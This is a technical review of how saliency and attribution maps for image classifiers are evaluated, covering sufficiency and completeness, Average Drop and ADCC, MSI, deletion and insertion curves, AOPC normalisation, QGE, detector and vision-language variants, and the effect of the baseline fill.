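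They therefore add a threshold, $\delta$. A $\delta$-complete explanation must keep at least the fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence when shown alone, and a 1-complete explanation must reproduce that confidence exactly. Adjustment pixels are the extra pixels that bring a $\delta$-complete explanation to exactly the original confidence. For the washbasin, the $\delta$-complete explanation scored 0.757, more than the full image, and the adjustment pixels lowered the score to 0.60. The 1-complete explanation took up 82 per cent of the picture.

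#### How the search works

Finding these sets exactly is intractable. Kelly and Chockler prove that the underlying decision problems are co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves them efficiently in general. Their program instead looks for approximate answers in a greedy way:

1. It ranks all pixels by their estimated causal influence on the class, using an existing tool called ReX.
2. It moves down the ranking, adding each pixel to a blank image and removing the same pixel from the original.
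3. It stops when the growing image has the original class with enough confidence and the shrinking image has lost that class.
4. To reach 1-completeness, it adds further pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. If the confidence is too low, it adds influential pixels, and if it is too high, it adds pixels with little or no influence.

The greedy search takes only about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, but the sets it finds may contain pixels that a full search would drop.

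A classifier is monotonic if adding more of the image to a sufficient set of pixels never changes the class. Assuming this property might simplify the search. For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient explanation shares at least one pixel with every necessary one. If the two sets had no pixels in common, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set visible, so the class would stay the same and the removed set would not be necessary.

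Real image classifiers are not monotonic. ResNet50 recognised a ladybird from a small set of pixels in a photograph, but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed its answer to "eft", a young newt. Given the whole photograph, it answered "ladybird" again. A region can therefore pass the retention test while a slightly larger one fails, and a test at a single cut-off, such as 10 per cent, may pass or fail by chance.

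#### How much of an image is enough

Kelly and Chockler ran their program with three networks on three datasets, using ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM in turn to rank the pixels. All three rankings led to sufficient and complete sets, so the comparison is based on the size of those sets, and a better ranking should need fewer pixels.

The average sufficient set was about 4 per cent of the image with ReX and about 14 per cent with LIME. Grad-CAM varied widely between networks. It needed about 2,600 pixels on ResNet50 (5 per cent of a standard 224 × 224 image) and about 30,500 on the transformer Swin (61 per cent). The 1-complete explanations were similar in size for all three methods, at 53 per cent of the image for ReX, 54 for LIME and 59 for Grad-CAM.

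Preserving the model's score takes 53 per cent of the image, over ten times the 4 per cent needed to preserve its answer. This difference is the most useful result here. Calling an explanation complete means little without specifying which of the two it preserves. The very small sufficient sets also raise the separate problem of soundness, since other small parts of the same photograph might support a wrong class equally well.

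The program also records what the model predicts after the complete explanation is removed. In one image, removing the pixels around a colobus monkey's muzzle changed the prediction to guenon, another kind of monkey. The model apparently used those pixels to tell one kind of monkey from another, and the rest of the image was still enough for it to predict a monkey. An ordinary comprehensiveness score would show only that the model's confidence in "colobus" had fallen.

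### Why size needs a penalty

A map that highlights the whole image is always complete, because the retention test removes nothing and the gap is exactly zero. The causal definitions rule this out by requiring minimality, but metrics that score an existing map need another safeguard.

Average Drop does not penalise a map for highlighting almost the whole image. To demonstrate this, *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* introduced Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top-left corner. The map depends on neither the model nor the image. On VGG-16 its Average Drop was 0.15 per cent, against 26.13 for the best real method, and its Average Increase was 45.51 per cent, against 24.75. The Average Increase is so high because blacking out one corner pixel changes the score very slightly, and nearly half of those changes happen to be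 upward.

Several fixes have been proposed. A poster on the explanation method Opti-CAM (2023) proposes adding Average Gain, which measures how large the increases are as well as how often they occur, so Fake-CAM's tiny increases count for almost nothing. But Opti-CAM searches for the map that maximizes the score on the multiplied image, so it is likely to do well on Average Gain.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* instead combines Average Drop with two other quantities in a score called ADCC. *Complexity* is the average value in the map. *Coherency* is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method produces from the multiplied image. All three run from 0 to 1, and ADCC is their harmonic mean, with complexity and drop reversed so that higher is better:

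$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3 \left( \frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Average Drop}} \right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean in which one term is 1 − complexity, and a harmonic mean is close to zero whenever one of its terms is. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero.

A slightly more sophisticated fake map can still score well on ADCC. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is 0.5. Its coherency should be perfect if the two odd pixels stay in place, since the map is then the same for every image. A photograph at half brightness is still easy to recognise, so the drop in confidence is small. If the drop were 10 per cent, ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73, well above the 0.54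 that Grad-CAM achieved on VGG-16. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM scored about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

Domeniconi and colleagues also built a dataset in which the location of the evidence was known, by placing simple shapes on busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the class. Of the metrics they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the true location. They propose keeping coherency and complexity but replacing Average Drop with a test that compares removing the highest-ranked pixels with removing the lowest-ranked ones.

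The criticism has had a limited effect. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues decline to report Average Drop and Average Increase because of the known flaw. But a review from the same year, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, still lists both as widely used.

#### Subtracting the area

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, charge for size directly. Their score, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), begins with a heatmap whose values run from 0 to 1. A threshold $\alpha$ divides the image into the mask, where the values are higher, and the rest. The score is then:

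$$\mathrm{MSI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ (A_{\text{mask}} - A_{\text{rest}}) + (\bar{A}_{\text{show}} - \bar{A}_{\text{hide}}) \right] - \text{area}$$

Every $A$ is a prediction accuracy:

- $A_{\text{mask}}$ is the accuracy when only the mask is visible.
- $A_{\text{rest}}$ is the accuracy when only the rest is visible.
- $\bar{A}_{\text{show}}$ is the average accuracy as the visible part of the mask shrinks to its highest-valued pixels.
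- $\bar{A}_{\text{hide}}$ is the average accuracy when the rest has already gone and the mask then loses its pixels, starting with the highest values.

The area is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. MSI subtracts this area from a term that lies between −1 and 1, so MSI can't exceed 1 and could in principle go as low as −2.

The example with two dogs shows the purpose of $\bar{A}_{\text{hide}}$. If the mask covers one dog, the rest of the image is also enough for a correct answer, so $A_{\text{mask}} - A_{\text{rest}}$ is zero. An ordinary deletion test would give the same result. But computing $\bar{A}_{\text{hide}}$ involves removing the second dog before any of the first, so accuracy falls as the masked region disappears. If each dog fills 20 per cent of the picture, the mask with one dog can reach at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the mask with both can reach 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the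 partial explanation gets partial credit, which seems right.

Singh and colleagues compared two masks for the same handwritten digit. Both led to the correct answer, but one focused on the digit while the other covered most of the image.

| Mask | Score before the penalty | Area | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.864 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
| Oversized | 0.868 | 0.887 | −0.019 |

The usual insertion and deletion scores hardly distinguished these masks. MSI did, but only because of its area penalty, since the scores before the penalty were nearly equal.

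The relative weight given to area and accuracy is also arbitrary. Highlighting another 10 per cent of the image lowers the score as much as losing 0.10 in the accuracy part, whatever the image shows. If a model really uses a texture that fills 80 per cent of the image, a map that correctly highlights all of it can't score more than 0.2. The threshold $\alpha$ isn't fixed either, because the recommended procedure is to search for the value that gives the highest MSI on a given model and dataset.

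The paper also presents an explanation method, LAX, designed around the same two aims. LAX adds a small module to a frozen classifier and trains it to produce heatmaps. The training rewards heatmaps that still lead to the correct class when multiplied with the image, and that concentrate their values on few places. With the network ResNet18, LAX had the highest MSI on all three datasets:

| Dataset | LAX | Best other method |
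|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits on noisy backgrounds | 0.582 | 0.128 (KPCA-CAM) |
| Bird photographs (CUB-200) | 0.180 | −0.019 (Grad-CAM) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.007 | −0.206 (Finer-CAM) |

A method trained towards a metric should do well on it, so LAX's lead is better evidence about its training than about MSI. On the birds, the masks from LAX and Grad-CAM were almost the same size (0.265 and 0.264), and LAX led because its masks separated useful from useless pixels better. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher before the penalty (0.374 against 0.345) but lower after it, because its masks covered 60 per cent of the image and LAX's covered 34 per cent.

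### Other meanings of "completeness"

Many papers use "completeness" for a property that has little to do with keeping a region. An attribution map has *additive completeness* if its values add up to the difference between the model's score on the image and its score on a reference image $b$, often a black one:

$$\sum_i a_i = f_c(x) - f_c(b)$$

Suppose the husky photograph scores 0.90 and a black image scores 0.10. The map's values must then add up to the difference, 0.80. A map that gives the head 0.50, the body 0.25 and the background 0.05 satisfies completeness. This property is attractive because the map seems to account for the whole prediction.

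In *Soft Local Completeness* (2025), Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues object that anyone can meet this requirement by rescaling a map afterwards. Take a bad map that gives the head 1, the body 1 and the background 6. The sum is 8, so multiplying every value by 0.1 gives 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60, which add up to 0.80. The map still credits the background with most of the prediction. A flat map that gives each region 0.267 can also pass. They also point out that several respected methods don't meet the requirement by themselves but still do well on faithfulness tests. They conclude that additive completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

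Their remedy is to ask for the same sum on many parts of the image. They hide random patches, run the model on what is left, and require the values of the visible patches to add up to the score that remains, again minus the score of a black image. For a mask $m$ that leaves the image $x^m$ visible, the *completeness gap* is:

$$g(m) = \left[ f_c(x^m) - f_c(b) \right] - \sum_{i \in m} a_i$$

Each mask acts as a small retention test, and rescaling can't satisfy all of them at once. In one example, an image of an owl keeps a response of 0.8 under three different masks. Only a central strip containing the owl is visible under all three, so that strip must account for the full 0.8.

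Usually no map can satisfy every mask. With the two dogs, each dog alone raises the score by 0.85 and so do both together, but two values of 0.85 add up to 1.70. The method, called SLOC, therefore finds a compromise by minimising the squared gaps, each divided by the number of visible elements, along with terms that favour smooth and sparse maps. Without those extra terms, and with dogs of equal size, the compromise is about 0.64 for each dog. For the two wheels it is about 0.21 each. Additive completeness on its own would be satisfied by 0.425 for each part in both models, which doesn't show whether either part is enough or both are needed.

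Weiss Haddad and colleagues found that, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, SLOC beat the methods they compared it with on most tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance. This may be partly because the tests resemble the masked images that SLOC learns from.

Nauta and colleagues use "completeness" more broadly. In their review, a correct explanation tells "nothing but the truth" about the model, and a complete one tells "the whole truth". They distinguish *reasoning-completeness*, which is how much of the model's internal process the explanation describes, from *output-completeness*, which is how far it accounts for the model's output. A printout of every parameter would be fully reasoning-complete, but a heatmap can achieve only output-completeness. Highlighting one relevant pixel may be correct without being output-complete. Highlighting the full image is output-complete but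 probably wrong about which pixels matter.

They measure output-completeness with a Preservation Check, which keeps only the explanation, and a Deletion Check, which removes it. Comprehensiveness is therefore one of their measures of completeness. The map showing one of the two dogs would pass the Preservation Check and fail the Deletion Check, so calling it "output-complete" without naming the check would be ambiguous.

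Completeness can also mean that an explanation covers all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues note that the passages people had marked in their datasets were generally sufficient to support the answer but not necessarily complete, so they collected fuller annotations for some datasets. Benchmarks such as FunnyBirds, which uses computer-generated birds, check coverage at the level of body parts, and some studies ask people how complete an explanation seems.

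The difference could matter a great deal in medical imaging. If a scan shows three tumours and one is enough for the model to answer "malignant", a map that marks only that one has no sufficiency gap, but a radiologist who took it for a full list would miss the other two. Deleting the marked tumour would reveal the omission, because the score would stay high. But neither test can show that a map covers everything that could support the diagnosis, because a faithful map should leave out any tumour the model never learned to use.

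## Scoring a whole ranking with deletion and insertion curves

Most attribution maps rank every pixel or patch, but a deletion or retention test at a single cut-off only separates the highlighted region from the rest of the image, so it ignores most of the ranking. It can also pass or fail by chance, as when ResNet50 mistook the ladybird for a newt after a few more pixels became visible. Researchers therefore often repeat the test at many cut-offs, plot the model's scores as a curve and report the area under it.

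### From one cut-off to a curve

The procedure for a deletion curve is as follows:

1. Divide the image into units, such as pixels or square patches, and rank them by their values in the map.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the score of the class that the map explains.
3. Overwrite the highest-ranked unit, or a batch of units, with the fill. Run the model again and record the score of the same class.
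4. Continue down the ranking until none of the original image is left.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

An insertion curve starts from an image that is all fill and restores the units in the same order. A good ranking should make the deletion curve fall early, with a small area under it, and the insertion curve rise early, with a large area under it.

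Suppose a map divides a photograph of a husky into four equal patches and ranks them, and the classifier gives "husky" these scores:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath. Each step is 0.25 wide, and the two end points count half:

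$$\text{Deletion area} = 0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.30$$

$$\text{Insertion area} = 0.25 \times (0.05 + 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.45) \approx 0.64$$

Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives 0.34, a single number for which higher is better.

Both curves consist of the measurements from single cut-offs. If $R_k$ is the region made up of the top $k$ patches, then:

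$$f(x \setminus R_k) = f(x) - \mathrm{COMP}(x, R_k), \qquad f(x_{R_k}) = f(x) - \mathrm{GAP}(x, R_k)$$

For example, deleting the top patch lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40, so its comprehensiveness is 0.50. Keeping only that patch gives a score of 0.50, so its sufficiency gap is 0.40. Each point on the deletion curve is the original score minus the comprehensiveness at that cut-off, so the area under the curve is the original score minus an average of comprehensiveness over all the cut-offs.

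### Removing the least important parts first

An experimenter can also delete the patches in the opposite order, starting with the one the map ranks last. Removing that patch leaves the top three visible, which is the same image that insertion produces after three steps. The scores are therefore those of the insertion curve in reverse, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10, and the area under the curve is again 0.64.

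An insertion score is interchangeable with a least-important-first deletion score only if both tests use the same fill. Petsiuk and colleagues, whose RISE paper introduced deletion and insertion under those names, blacked out pixels for deletion but started insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph. They noted that the blurred start gave higher insertion scores for every method.

### Area over the perturbation curve

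Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already scored rankings of image regions in a similar way. They wanted a measure that did not depend on whether a heatmap looked right. In their example, a heatmap that marks the whole of a handwritten 3 evenly looks reasonable, but it doesn't show which strokes distinguish the 3 from an 8 or a 9. It also gives all those pixels the same rank, so a deletion test would remove them in an arbitrary order.

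Their method, region perturbation, replaces regions with random values in order of claimed importance. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one, where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x) - f(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

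The experimenter averages this over repeated random replacements and then over the images in a dataset. Every term in the AOPC is a comprehensiveness value, so higher is better, unlike the deletion area, for which lower is better.

The four-patch example has an AOPC of (0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.56. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the first term, which is always zero, and divides by the number of features, which gives 0.70. The trapezoid rule gives 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. These differences shrink with more steps, but with few steps they could easily exceed the difference between two explanation methods.

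Samek and colleagues compared three ways of making heatmaps on three large photograph datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network to distribute it over the pixels, outperformed gradients and an older method called deconvolution. The comparison was small, and several of the researchers had invented LRP, but the study established a way of comparing heatmaps that others could repeat.

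### Deletion and insertion scores in practice

Petsiuk and colleagues reported the areas under both curves for four explanation methods on ImageNet. One of these, the sliding-window method, covers one square of the image at a time and records how the score changes.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion ↓ | ResNet50 insertion ↑ | VGG16 deletion ↓ | VGG16 insertion ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
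| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best score in every column. It leads clearly in insertion, but in deletion on VGG16 it beats LIME by only 0.0034, and its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. RISE also builds its maps by masking the image, so the deletion test closely resembles the way RISE works.

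Insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but all four methods have worse deletion scores on it. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the values as better for ResNet50 and attribute this to its being the better classifier. One possible reason for the mixed result is that ResNet50 gives the class a higher probability when part of the photograph is missing, which would raise both curves. The difference between the columns would then reflect the networks and not the quality of the maps.

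### What the area hides

Two rankings can have the same area and still differ in ways that matter to a user. Suppose a second map of the husky produces deletion scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, which also give an area of 0.30. Deleting its top patch lowers the score by only 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the first map. But deleting its top two patches lowers the score by 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the first map. Someone who looks only at the brightest quarter of the heatmap is better off with the first map, while someone who looks at the brightest half may prefer the second.

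The area also gives late steps as much weight as early ones. Half the width of a full deletion curve comes from images that have lost more than half their content. Few users care how a map orders the least important half of a photograph, and the model's scores on images with so much removed may have little to do with how it handled the original. Stopping early avoids some of these problems, but areas are then comparable only between experiments that stop at the same point.

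Another summary is the smallest share of pixels, removed in ranked order, that changes the predicted class. It emphasizes the early part of the curve but, like any measure based on a change of decision, depends heavily on how close the original decision was.

Publishing the curve along with the area would solve much of this problem, but averaging the curves over a dataset can still hide a group of images on which the map fails.

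### Limits that depend on the model

An AOPC of 0.25 may be excellent for one model and poor for another. Edin and colleagues show why with four small models whose workings are known exactly. Each model takes four binary features, $a$ to $d$, and outputs 1 when all are on and 0 when all are off.

| How the model computes its output | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*c* + 0.4*d* | 0.50 | 0.75 |
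| 0.1*b* + 0.7*c* + 0.2*d* | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(*a* or *b*) + 0.3(*c* or *d*) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(*a* and *b*) + 0.3(*c* and *d*) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the first two models, each feature's contribution is its weight, so the correct ranking is known. The correct ranking scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature and its output drops sharply when that feature is removed. Both rankings are correct, but a researcher comparing the scores would conclude that the second model was easier to explain faithfully.

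The other two models are the "or" model, which is like the photograph where either dog was enough, and the "and" model, which is like the bicycle that needed both wheels. The worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, which is higher than the score of the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real language models. On the same dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They also found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC between models. Some claimed to have trained a model to be more interpretable, but the training might only have made the model rely on fewer words.

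Their remedy, normalised AOPC, places each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

An AOPC of 0.65 then becomes 0.60 for the first model in the table, 0.55 for the second and 0 for the fourth. Normalising preserves the order of two explanations of the same prediction, because both scores go through the same formula. But it can change which method has the better average over a dataset, since a given difference in AOPC has a larger effect on the average when the input has a narrow range.

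An exact search for the two limits has to consider every possible order of the features, and even ten features have 3,628,800 orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds up orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. They kept five for most of their text datasets but needed 1,000 for a set of news articles. For an image with 196 patches, keeping five would take about 97,000 runs of the model for each limit.

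The upper limit may also be misleading for images. The search picks the deletions that lower the score most, and some of these may work because the holes form a strange pattern that disrupts the model's prediction. A map that ranked the evidence correctly would then still fall short of the limit.

Rescaling between the blank and the intact image, as in the normalised version of sufficiency, takes less computation. It corrects for models that start or finish at different levels, but not for differences in how they combine features. The four models in the table already run from 1 to 0, so rescaling would not change any of their numbers.

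### Comparing an explanation with its reverse

The same score can also mean different things for two images, even with the same model, which is one reason to compare it with the score of a random ranking. But a single random ranking may happen to be unusually good or bad, and averaging the scores of many takes longer.

In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) propose the Quality Gap Estimate (QGE), which is an explanation's score minus the score of the same ranking reversed. An average ranking should have a QGE of about zero, because reversing it should make little difference to its score.

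For deletion and insertion, QGE amounts to the insertion area minus the deletion area. Eiras-Franco and colleagues measure quality as the model's average output while keeping more and more of the top-ranked features, which is essentially the insertion area. Repeating the measurement with the ranking reversed retraces the deletion curve. In the four-patch example, QGE is therefore 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. Symmetric Relevance Gain, which is meant to make results depend less on the fill, uses the same difference.

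To test the idea, Eiras-Franco and colleagues trained small networks on two tabular datasets, with nine and ten variables, so that they could score every possible ranking for a given input. They checked how often QGE put two rankings in the same order as the original quality score. On the ten-variable data, it did so for 85 per cent of pairs. Comparing against random rankings took more than six samples to do as well, while QGE needs only one extra curve.

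They also measured reliability on ImageNet with ResNet-18. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a metric stays stable under minor disturbances to the input or model and reacts to severe ones. Comparison with a single random ranking scored 0.634, and QGE scored 0.849. QGE also preserved the order of rankings better than random comparison did, but its advantage was much smaller when they ranked individual pixels instead of large blocks.

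QGE scores are not comparable across models. For the first two models in the table above, reversing the correct ranking produces the lowest possible AOPC, so a perfect explanation has a gap of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 for the first model and 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 for the second. Normalised AOPC would give both a score of 1, but it takes far more computation.

### Boxes, regions and frames

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so the experimenter has to decide which number to plot. The obvious choice, the highest confidence of any box with the right class, can mislead when the image contains several objects of that class. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of two people beside a robotic arm. Deleting most of one person barely lowers the curve for "human"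 because the detector still finds the other.

Their measure, D-Deletion, counts a box only if it has the right class and is in the right place. At each step $k$, the score is:

$$s_k = \max_j \; O_j \cdot \mathbb{1}[C_j = C_t] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{IoU}(L_j, L_t) > \gamma]$$

Here $O_j$ is the confidence of box $j$, $C_j$ is its class and $L_j$ is its position, while $C_t$ and $L_t$ are the class and position of the original detection. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and $\gamma$ is the minimum overlap. The rest of the procedure is the same as for an ordinary deletion curve.

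Andres and colleagues tested three explanation methods on pictures of battery kits, which often contained several identical batteries. For individual batteries, D-RISE, a version of RISE that explains one box at a time, had an ordinary deletion score of 0.621, which looks poor, but a D-Deletion score of 0.031, because deleting the highlighted pixels removed the battery being explained and left the others in place. Averaged over all object types, the D-Deletion scores were 0.034 for D-RISE, 0.084 for LIME and 0.147 for RISE.

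The dataset had only seven images, and the comparison favours D-RISE because D-RISE builds its maps from overlap and confidence, the same two quantities D-Deletion measures, while the other two methods produced one map for all the batteries. The results are better evidence that ordinary deletion fails in crowded scenes than that D-RISE is the best method.

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so its output for one object is a region of probabilities. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) averages the probability of the class over that region. It then replaces the top-ranked 20 per cent of pixels inside the region with the mean colour and divides the fall in this average by its original value. A second test does the same with the top-ranked pixels outside the region, to measure how much the prediction depends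 on the surroundings. Both tests use one cut-off instead of a full curve.

Sakib and colleagues' explanation method, DEA, combines gradients with the results of masking squares of the image. It did better on deletion than a strong gradient method in all 17 runs across two datasets. Masking squares alone did better still, which is unsurprising because it measures almost the same change as the deletion test. Insertion ranked the methods differently, with the most diffuse gradient method first on both datasets. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to insertion favouring broader maps and advise against using it alone to rank methods.

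They call a large effect from outside the region leakage and treat it as a fault, but a faithful map should include the surroundings if the model relies on them.

For video, the units can be whole frames, regions within frames, or both. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) run all three kinds of faithfulness test on video classifiers. Their controls include a random one and one based on the centre of the picture.

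### Sentences

Vision-language models answer questions about images one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the class score is usually replaced with the log-likelihood of a fixed response. The experimenter changes the image, feeds the model the same response and adds up the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens. Averaging over the tokens keeps long responses from scoring lower just because they are long.

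*Saliency-R1* uses the model's original response and rescales the result so that 0 corresponds to a blank image and 100 to the intact one. On 1,000 images from a captioning dataset, deleting the top 5 per cent of pixels lowered the score to 70.96 with the paper's own maps, compared with 76.42 for the next best method and 86.19 for Grad-CAM. Restoring the top 5 per cent to a blank image recovered almost nothing with any method, with all scores between −0.12 and 0.06. Removing the pixels that the paper's maps rank highest therefore does considerable damage, but those pixels are not enough on their own. At 15 per cent, a competing method called TAM led on insertion by 23.54 to 14.39, so the paper's maps are clearly ahead on deletion but not on insertion.

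*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which rises as the model becomes less certain. It deletes up to 90 per cent of the pixels, divides the perplexity by its value on the intact image and computes the area under the curve of this ratio. A larger area is better when the most important pixels are deleted first, and a smaller area is better when the least important are deleted first. The perplexity is computed on the correct answer instead of the model's own, so for questions the model got wrong, the curve does not concern the answer it gave.

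Bousselham and colleagues' method scored 18.10 on ImageNet with the model BakLLaVA and 2.31 with LLaVA-1.5. They warn that the range of scores varies between models, so these numbers don't mean that the explanations were eight times better for BakLLaVA.

The same results show the value of testing both orders. With BakLLaVA, the Integrated Gradients method came second when the most important pixels were removed first, with an area of 13.50. But when the *least* important were removed first, its area was 12.77. Both orders did almost equal damage, so the ranking contained little information about what the model relied on. For DEX-AR, by contrast, the two areas were 18.10 and 2.48.

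On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the curves were nearly flat. If deletion had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. With LLaVA-1.5 and the most important pixels deleted first, all the methods had areas between 0.88 and 0.93. Removing most of the image apparently made little difference on average to the model's confidence in the correct answer, perhaps because the wording of many questions already suggested it. A deletion curve can't distinguish good maps from bad ones when the model hardly uses the image.

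### Image evidence in a model's reasoning

Some vision-language models cite image evidence as they reason by zooming in on part of the picture and adding the enlarged crop to their chain of reasoning. The crop looks like an explanation of the answer, so experimenters can test it much as they would test a highlighted region.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced each crop with a wrong part of the same picture while keeping the written reasoning fixed. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had another model, GPT-4o, insert mistakes into the text. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on V* Bench, which asks about small details in high-resolution photographs:

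| Model | Wrong crop | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 |

Both changes from textual mistakes were statistically significant, but neither change from wrong crops was. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the visual evidence.

That conclusion may be too strong. The models still had the original photograph, so the evidence in the crop was still available, as it was with the second dog. The written reasoning was also unchanged, and it may already have described what the correct crop contained. The experiment shows that the final answer rarely depended on having the correct crop at that point, but the crop may still have influenced the text before the answer.

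Liu and colleagues also ran a retention test, in which GPT-4o tried to answer each question from the crops alone. It answered correctly for 59 per cent of DeepEyes's crops and 41 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's. This measures whether the crops contain enough information for GPT-4o, but the model that chose them may need more or less.

They then trained a model with a reward for crops that were small and sufficient for a correct answer. The share of sufficient crops rose to 76 per cent, and wrong crops now lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, a statistically significant drop. Mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by 17.80 points, so the written reasoning still influenced the answer far more than the crops did.

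## What replaces the removed pixels

The fill that replaces deleted pixels can decide which explanation gets the better score, even for a model with only two inputs.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a model computes $f = x_1 + 3x_2$, and its inputs are $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 1$. The output is 9. These are the results of deleting each feature with two different fills:

| Fill | Score without $x_1$ | Fall | Score without $x_2$ | Fall |
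|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| −2 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

Feature $x_1$ is more important than $x_2$ with a fill of 0, but less important with a fill of −2. In any linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $b$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - b)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. In this example the two drops are equal at $b = -1.5$, so any lower fill makes $x_2$ the more important feature.

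Both fills in the table are realistic. Software usually rescales photographs before a network processes them, so that the mean colour becomes 0 and black becomes roughly −2. Choosing between the two fills is therefore much like choosing between grey and black.

Both answers are correct, because each fall compares the actual input with a different alternative. Explanation methods also make such a comparison, often implicitly. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the features 6 and 3, which is the right order for a fill of 0, while the plain gradient gives them 1 and 3, which is the right order for a fill of −2. The choice of fill therefore determines which of these two methods scores better.

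Neural networks add a second problem. A photograph with a grey rectangle in it is out-of-distribution, or unlike the images the network was trained on. The score may fall because the network reacts to the rectangle's colour or sharp edges, not because content is missing. The linear model doesn't have this problem, because it treats −2 like any other number. Making the altered images more realistic may therefore solve the second problem but not the first.

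### Eleven fills on one network

*Back to the Baseline* shows how much the fill matters in practice. Its experiments on ResNet50 covered 11 fills and about 14,000 explanations from a dozen methods. Five fills were single colours, such as the mean colour of the dataset, and two were random noise. Two shuffled the removed pixels, either locally or across the whole image. The last two broke the image down into waves and scrambled either their strengths or their positions.

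The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the fill, as it did on the vision transformer. The ranking by insertion score was much steadier, although it varied somewhat on the transformer.

The paper explains the instability with two proofs about linear models. In the first, removed features are set to 0. Removing feature $i$ then lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so the best deletion order runs from the largest $w_i x_i$ to the smallest. Gradient times input produces exactly this order, as do RISE, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, here all zeros).

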